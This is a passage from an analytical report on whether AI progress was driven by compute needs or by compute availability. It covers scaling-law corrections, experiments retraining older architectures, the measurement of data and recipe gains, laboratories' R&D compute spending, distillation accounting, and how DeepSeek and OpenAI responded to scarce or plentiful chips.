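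These numbers are rough, especially for GPT-3 and MT-NLG, which were trained on different text from the models used to derive the formula. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute to train MT-NLG, but 1.3 times would have achieved the same predicted loss if MT-NLG had wasted the same proportion of its compute as GPT-3. On a chart of training compute, MT-NLG looks like a large increase in what language models require, but most of that increase came from a mistake in the training method.

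The frontier claim is that each new level needed about as much compute as developers first used for it. Here that overstates what a Transformer needed by a factor of three to six, but the claim holds for what developers needed at the time, because nobody knew the right split between model size and training data until DeepMind had trained those 400 models.

DeepMind used the saving to train a better model with the same compute budget. A developer limited by its budget would do the same, but the choice is weak evidence of such a limit because a fair comparison with Gopher called for equal compute anyway.

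The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can vary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it stays near 20 only because α and β are nearly equal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

Many developers now deliberately train smaller models on more data than the best ratio, because smaller models cost less to run. By Hoffmann's formula, a model of 10 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss after about 14 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.5 times Chinchilla's compute, but generating each token would take only a seventh as much. The formula may not hold that far from the sizes it was fitted to. If it roughly holds, some of the compute in today's training runs makes models cheaper to run and isn't needed to reach their level of performance.

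### Retraining old methods

Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models with older methods under controlled conditions to find out what had made pre-training more efficient. They set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed modern components one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

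No single component saved much compute. A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with a modern optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

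The gains also overlapped. If the separate savings multiplied, reverting four components together would have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each component works best with others of its own generation, so removing one from a modern design makes its contribution look larger than it is. For this reason, studies that add up improvements from separate papers will tend to overstate the total.

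They then trained models of three designs at different sizes. The oldest design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It was the standard network for language before the Transformer. The other two were a modern Transformer and a "retro" one that lacked the components introduced after 2017. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers trained all the models on the same web text with the same tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

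At a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the estimated floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widened because the two models' curves of loss against compute have different slopes.

| Method | Fitted exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400× |
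| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700× |

The exponents imply that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in C. The curves for the two Transformers are nearly parallel, so the components added after 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

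The gain from Hoffmann's correction also depends on scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who had followed Kaplan's advice exactly would gain about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴ by switching to Hoffmann's split of compute between model size and data. In the range that Kaplan and colleagues could test, their advice was nearly as good as Hoffmann's.

Extending all this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following totals:

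| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7× |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× |
| Together | 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. "Everything else" includes a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, better tokenisation or an error in the slopes could explain the gap.

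The estimated savings are much smaller at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20×, less than the 32× gain they credit to Moore's law over a decade. Even multiplying the 7.9× gain they measured at the easy target by published estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenisation gives about 76×.

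### Progress measured against what?

When scaling slopes differ, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the compute, which grows at the historical rate. The compute-equivalent gain of these models over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero.

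In a 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes explains how this affects the published rates. He imagines a world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only scales them up. If their advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, an analyst using the 2024 study's method would find seven years of steady algorithmic improvement, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch.

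A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the study's regression need not go wrong in this way. The data includes models of many sizes from every period, so if later models did no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. But the same reader granted that compute and date are hard to separate in that data. The retraining experiments help because they measure directly how an LSTM performs with more compute, at least within the range tested.

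### Better data or better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Their experiments therefore leave out improvements in data, which may account for the larger part of recent progress. According to Epoch AI, Beren Millidge makes the best case for that view. He points to the change from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, written to cover the tasks on which people judge models. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells it to laboratories, had revenue above $1 billion.

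Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using 3% of its training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, which the distillation required.

An experiment published in September 2026 compared the gains from better model recipes with the gains from better data. It used a public recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and a public dataset for each of the same years. The experimenters trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size each time, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in recipes over the same period reduced it by a factor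 of 3.7.

When the recipe and the data changed together, efficiency grew 1.57× a year. That is about 15× over six years, a third of the 44× expected if the separate gains multiplied. The experimenters still describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid. Effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute, since scores do not rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Noise may also contribute to the shortfall, because most cells in the grid rest on a single run.

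Models do better on the easy tests when their training data resembles the tests. Those trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. The result might have been reversed on a programming test.

Compute savings may also be the wrong measure for much of the work on model recipes. Many recipe changes keep very large runs from failing, for example by preventing sudden jumps in the size of adjustments to the model's weights or by using less memory. Such failures are rare at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an experiment at that scale can show no gain from a change that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible. These changes let developers use more compute, which directly affects the trend, without reducing the compute that any task needs.

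### A fixed target against the clock

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to a pure fixed-task test. Since May 2024, people have competed to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as possible. Because the target stays the same, any improvement must shorten the run.

A shorter run is not always a cheaper one in operations, however. Training time follows

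time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

and a contestant can set a record by changing any term on the right that the rules leave open. A better optimiser reaches the target in fewer steps and so reduces the operations. Muon, an optimiser that speedrunners adopted early, is one; a commenter on Byrnes's essay puts its saving at about 2×. But the records also include a 9% gain from nothing more than a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. That change made the chips do the same work faster. It lowers the bill, while fixed-task compute stays where it was.

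Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5× a year, and attribute the drop to algorithmic progress. Because the figure measures time, it may also include gains from software that uses the chips more fully.

Byrnes makes a rough attempt to separate the two for nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, when the original cost about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold fall breaks down as follows:

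| Source | Factor | Fewer operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | no |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | yes |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | no |
| Better data | 8× | yes |

On this split, the number of operations fell about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year, while the cost fell about 2.5× a year. Nanochat trains for three hours on eight H100 chips, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at ordinary utilisation. At a similar scale, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data-and-recipe experiment found a rate of 1.57× a year, close to the 1.7× here. The agreement is weak evidence, because Byrnes chose his factors to see whether they could explain a total he already knew, and he says he is not an expert.

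He is right more generally that savings from better hardware use are limited, because utilisation cannot pass 100%. In figures collected by the same commenter, utilisation was 30% for one published training system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers had to work hard to keep utilisation flat, since larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips.

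This work is also easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a laboratory that buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, and brings it back to 60% with better software. If the laboratory reports the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, and an outsider then multiplies that gain by the growth in compute, the outsider counts the same improvement twice. He suspects something like this is behind Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× algorithmic progress a year, which would come to 16,000× over seven years.

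The controlled evidence indicates that the number of operations needed to reach a modest fixed target falls by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2 a year. OpenAI measured a rate in the same range, 1.7× a year, for matching AlexNet's performance in a different field, image classification.

### When savings grow with the run

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, but the two are not independent when a method's efficiency gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77× at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets it was 352×, even with Kaplan's inferior split of compute between model size and data. Developers got most of that increase by running the same kind of network on more chips, which required no invention after 2017.

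*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that if compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. The estimate uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, which had a higher total. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed compute comes from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

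This weakens a common argument for the availability reading. The argument is that developers cannot have needed ever larger training runs, because the compute needed for a given result fell 22,000-fold in eleven years. For the modest results that developers could reach in 2012, the compute needed probably fell only by a factor in the tens. Reductions by a factor in the thousands apply to results that nobody could have reached with an LSTM, and only developers with large training runs could benefit from them.

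The Transformer's better exponent also gave developers a reason to buy more compute. Halving the reducible error takes 31,000 times the compute under the LSTM's fitted exponent and 1,700 times under the Transformer's. The second factor is still enormous, but a developer deciding in 2018 whether to enlarge its runs stood to gain much more from doing so than it would have a few years earlier. In the toy model, the Transformer raised both A, the efficiency of each operation, and the benefit of adding more operations.

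Falling compute needs and growing budgets therefore depended on each other. Larger budgets turned a modest improvement into a very large one, and the improvement made larger budgets worthwhile. This doesn't show which came first in any particular year, because a developer that happened to have spare chips in 2018 would have discovered the Transformer's steeper curve just as surely as one trying to reach a target.

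A laboratory with a small, fixed budget gains much less from new architectures than the headline rates suggest. Forecasts may therefore be too optimistic if they assume that the compute it needs to match today's frontier results will fall by a factor of three or more each year. Better data and distillation might still bring those results within its reach, as DistilBERT's case suggests.

### How far the result can be trusted

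Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models. Their largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging from the model sizes and the 40 tokens per parameter they used, so extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP extends the fitted line by a factor of 100,000. Over that distance, small errors in slope become large errors in the total. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total would be 485× or 35,860× instead of 3,360×. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten either way, but the finding that most of the gain depends on scale holds throughout that range.

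Epoch AI adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale. A trend that is straight between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP may bend at larger scales, just as Kaplan's advice on model size did not hold when tested on larger models. The exponents are not settled even for Transformers. Hoffmann's constants give 0.154 and Gundlach's experiments give 0.093, so halving the reducible error takes 91 times as much compute by the first estimate and 1,700 times as much by the second. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to different text and tokenization, and another group using the same tokens found 0.092 to 0.106. This nearly twentyfold disagreement is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer compute requirements from a scaling law.

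The older method, the LSTM, may also have been badly tuned. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers at every size, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Earlier work recommended training LSTMs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but an LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. On the LSTM's fitted curve, making up that difference would take roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the whole measured gap between LSTM and Transformer at the easier target. Gundlach and colleagues found this improvement and used it, but there may be others they didn't find.

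Better tuning that helped LSTMs equally at all sizes would lower the 352× without changing the slope, so the gain would still grow with scale. The untested settings would overturn this result only if they helped large LSTMs much more than small ones. The researchers tested the most obvious candidate, a second layer, and it did worse at every size. Limiting all the models to 128 tokens at a time, by contrast, probably favored the LSTMs, because a running summary loses less over a short passage than over a long one.

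Work on speech also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but some earlier studies in other areas found that exponents changed little from one architecture to another. The extrapolated gap of 77× at 2017 budgets is close to the 60× that the 2024 study inferred from published models, and somewhat above a separate estimate of 20–50×. These comparisons support the size of the gap at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, two orders of magnitude more compute than the experiments used, but there is much less evidence for the extrapolation beyond that point.

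Gundlach and colleagues may err in the opposite direction by counting mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, with the gain rising with compute in both. These estimates differ widely in size, but if the gain does rise with compute, even more of the total depends on scale.

The gain from better data is the hardest to extrapolate. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen training data. Mediocre text does little harm to a large model, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train it on. Forethought cites a paper which claims that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, the 12× gain from better data would shrink in larger runs.

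But newer datasets are also bigger, which matters more as compute grows. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 450-million-parameter model with about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, barely more than the largest run in the experiment. Any larger run would have to repeat text or depart from the best ratio, so OpenWebText would fall further behind a modern dataset with every increase in compute. An experiment that stops at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute in Grok 4's run, cannot show whether data gains at the frontier are smaller than 12× or much larger.

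## Compute spent on finding better methods

One objection is that the compute needed for a fixed task falls only because developers spend the difference on experiments and on larger models whose outputs train smaller ones. On this view, machine learning requires as much compute as it ever did. The strength of the objection depends on how much compute is used outside the final training run, and on whether anyone could have found the better methods without that compute.

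### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. According to press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, the company spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It also recorded a $1 billion charge for research compute, which it was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute, meaning all compute except what serves customers.

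Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D compute. The inputs are rough, and the investor documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. But even with every assumption at its upper end, GPT-4.5's run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute.

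In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
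| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations will differ. Chips are idle more often during research, while people debug failed jobs or wait between experiments. If experiments perform half as many operations per dollar as final runs, then final runs that receive 10% of the spending perform 18% of the operations.

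OpenAI's final runs probably took an even smaller share in 2025, because the main run was smaller and R&D compute was projected to be about $9 billion. That projection now looks about right, since Epoch AI has found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, and half of its reported $16 billion cloud bill is $8 billion.

The best figures for 2026 come from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At least $5.93 billion of that, or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, up from at least 51% a year earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill for all of 2025, including serving customers, at $7.33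 billion. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so the chips it used for research would not otherwise have sat idle. It did not say how much of the R&D compute went to final training runs.

Heavy spending on research does not by itself offset the fall in the compute needed for a fixed task. Suppose developers spend nine dollars on other R&D for every dollar they spend on a final training run. Including that R&D makes each run ten times as expensive in every year, but the total still falls at the same yearly rate. To offset a threefold yearly fall, total R&D spending, including the final run, would have to triple every year relative to spending on the run. After three years, the run's share of the total would drop from 10% to less than 0.4%. The shares in the table are far above that, but they come from different companies at about the same time, so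 they can't show a trend.

### Counting the teacher

A model trained by distillation or on synthetic data (material, usually text, generated by another model) is a student that gets some of the benefit of its teacher's earlier and often much larger training run, but the count of the student's training compute excludes that run. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that generated its data, and leaves the question open.

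DistilBERT, the student that nearly matched BERT, shows what is at stake. Call BERT's training compute 100 units and DistilBERT's 3. If n students of the same size share the teacher equally, then

compute per student = 3 + 100/n

| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student | Saving relative to BERT | Compute for teacher and all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | none | 103 |
| 2 | 53 | 1.9× | 106 |
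| 10 | 13 | 7.7× | 130 |
| 100 | 4 | 25× | 400 |

Distillation cuts compute by a factor of 33 if we ignore the compute used for the teacher, BERT, but it saves nothing if we attribute all of that compute to one student. We could also attribute part of it to the people who used BERT itself, which would reduce every student's share.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students lowers the first student's total from 103 units to 13 when nine other teams train students, although nothing about the first student has changed. The division is reasonable bookkeeping, but it doesn't measure what a training run needs. A team needs 3 more units if it already has BERT and 103 if it starts from nothing. Ten teams that share a teacher need 130 units in total, while ten separate runs of BERT's size would take 1,000. For a whole field, then, most of the reduction in compute from distillation is real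 as long as the teacher has several students.

The teacher also uses compute to generate the training data. Training a student with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. A teacher with ten times as many parameters needs about 2 × 10N × D, or 20ND, operations to generate those tokens, which is over three times the student's training compute. Developers can spread this compute across several students only if they train them on the same text.

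Learning from teacher models cannot explain the whole fall in the compute needed for a fixed task. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. The networks that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute learned from labelled photographs, without a teacher model. For recent language models, though, a teacher's influence is hard to exclude. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often gives its name as Claude. Z.ai may have distilled Anthropic's model, or GLM-5 may have picked up the name from web pages containing Claude's writing. In the second case, GLM-5 would have benefited from a teacher model even if Z.ai never intended to use one.

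### What discovery has cost

If new methods come only from large experiments, a training run that uses little compute still depends on runs that used a lot. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

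The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. That is about a millionth of what Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is also about five times OpenAI's estimate for the Transformer's main training run alone, so most of the compute was used for other models and comparisons. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these compute the same result more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check that they worked. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training across many chips, needed hardware running at 50,000 teraFLOP/s, about the speed of 50 H100s.

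About half of the innovations in Barnett's count would have been possible under a cap on compute at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count gives every innovation the same weight. In the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, most of the efficiency gain came from two changes, the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction to model size. The Transformer took little compute to discover, but Chinchilla, the run with which DeepMind tested Hoffmann's correction, took about 15,000 times the compute used in the Transformer paper.

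Barnett's figures also count only published experiments, which excludes failures, early exploration and most later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. They leave out closed laboratories' unpublished methods and everything in post-training. He therefore calls his totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The innovations may have required less, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

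That distinction also matters for Barnett's trend. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, compute per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The hardware behind the innovations grew 2.1× a year, much faster than hardware performance per dollar, which improved 1.3×. Perhaps the easy discoveries had been made and new ones needed larger experiments. Or perhaps researchers used more compute because they had more chips. Barnett thinks this is at least part of the explanation, because innovations with more hardware behind them also used more operations. The growth in research compute can therefore be explained in the same two ways as the growth in training runs.

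### Researchers or compute

Better methods might come from more experiments or from more careful thought about which experiments to run. If researchers can replace compute, a laboratory with few chips could hire its way to the same discoveries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. They looked at how the mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

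ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a firm shifts its budget towards whichever gets relatively cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 more of one is useless without more of the other. The estimate is 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a firm uses six times as much compute per employee.

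Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to frontier scale. That number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, so the equation gains a term for training compute. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

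The two versions give different results because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive. Firms spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They would do that as operations got cheaper if compute were a good substitute for labor. But if the relevant price is that of a frontier-sized experiment, their spending share grew as the price rose, so they probably can't replace compute with labor.

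The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and compute, wages and training runs all rose over the same years. Whitfill and Wu also had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps to explain why it fits 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed. It probably did change at OpenAI in 2025, when R&D spending rose and the main final run shrank.

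Barnett's trend is some evidence against the second version. If useful experiments had to grow as fast as frontier training runs, the compute behind published innovations should have grown 4–5× a year, but it grew 2.5×. However, the experiments most likely to grow that fast are the large confirmation runs that laboratories don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues call the result on substitution inconclusive, and Tadepalli, who needs a similar elasticity for a model of automated research, varies it from 0 to 0.83.

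*The Main Resource is the Human*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. They cited talent more often than compute as the constraint on their work. The survey covered the field broadly and predates today's largest training runs, so it is better evidence about ordinary projects than about frontier laboratories. An ordinary project can also produce something as important as the Transformer.

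Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute are perfect complements, doubling only one would produce no additional progress. A better but more expensive test would randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams.

Laboratories now use compute to do some of their researchers' work, which is changing the question this report asks. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share, which may still be small.

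### The first developer to reach a level

The first developer to reach a new level of performance also has to pay for the experiments that fail. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a programme whose final run costs $100 million costs about $1 billion in total. By that measure, reaching the new level takes roughly ten times the compute recorded in the training-compute series.

Research can also directly limit the size of the final run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI kept GPT-5's final run small partly because its new post-training techniques needed more testing before they would work at GPT-4.5's scale, and the company had neither the time nor the compute for those experiments. If so, GPT-5's smaller run doesn't show that OpenAI had all the compute it could use.

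A developer that follows the leader should be able to skip much of the search for better methods. It can read papers, hear rumours, study the leader's model or train on that model's outputs, which leaves more of its budget for final runs. Denain and Wu checked this prediction against their three companies. MiniMax fits, since it put the highest share into final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

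The absolute amounts differ more than the shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs in 2024, against roughly $110 million at MiniMax and $190 million at Z.ai in the periods they disclosed. Some of that gap will be the extra expense of going first. The rest may only reflect how much money OpenAI had, because a laboratory with a large budget will try more ideas, including ones a poorer laboratory would drop after a small test. Counting research compute therefore raises the estimate of what developers used to reach a new level of capability, but it doesn't show that they needed all of it.

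## What developers did when compute was scarce or plentiful

In late 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all adopted a new method, using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through a problem before answering. They had very different amounts of compute. xAI had just built a very large cluster, while US export controls restricted the chips DeepSeek could buy. This unplanned comparison shows how each company responded to a large gain in efficiency and to having many chips or few.

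Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for the main models alongside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the compute figure | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | confident | 133.1 |
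| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |

The uncertainty in an ECI score typically extends about 3 points below the estimate and 5 to 8 above it, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

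### GPT-5's smaller final run

By these figures, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute and scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run mainly to the returns on post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would have been enough for the same performance.

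An extra dollar also bought more in post-training. Tripling the $2 million spent on post-training costs another $4 million and helps at least as much as tripling the $20 million spent on pre-training, which costs another $40 million. But this advantage disappears as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then be expensive too.

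OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and made an even better model. But it was short of time and experiment compute, as described above, and Epoch AI thinks it also lacked post-training data. OpenAI had reason to hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger one.

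In the toy model from the section on the two readings, a developer shrinks its run after an efficiency gain only if it has a fixed target or its returns level off quickly. OpenAI fits neither case well, since its total spending on R&D compute was rising. But the toy model assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale and that training runs are the only use for compute. If the new techniques worked only on smaller models at first, a smaller run could give the best result by the deadline, whatever the budget. Expected return therefore explains the size of GPT-5's run better than either need or supply.

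In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, which it called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected the easy gains from post-training to run out and OpenAI to have many more chips. It also warned that a shortage of good training data might prevent the increase.

OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-6 Astra, but Greg Brockman said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, which supports Epoch AI's prediction that the model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If the chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass GPT-4.5's estimated total after about 147 days. Chips twice as fast would take about 73 days. Runs of that length are ordinary, so the prediction was probably right. However, this doesn't help show whether compute grew because machine learning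 required it or because developers could spend more, since Epoch AI expected both the need for pre-training compute and the supply of chips to rise.

### DeepSeek under export controls

The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. It acted for national policy reasons, regardless of what DeepSeek expected from larger training runs. If the controls limited DeepSeek, they are therefore a better test than a company's own decision about how many chips to buy.

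DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost breakdown doesn't list that model's training. If DeepSeek divided its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a $5.6 million run would imply about $58 million of R&D compute in total.

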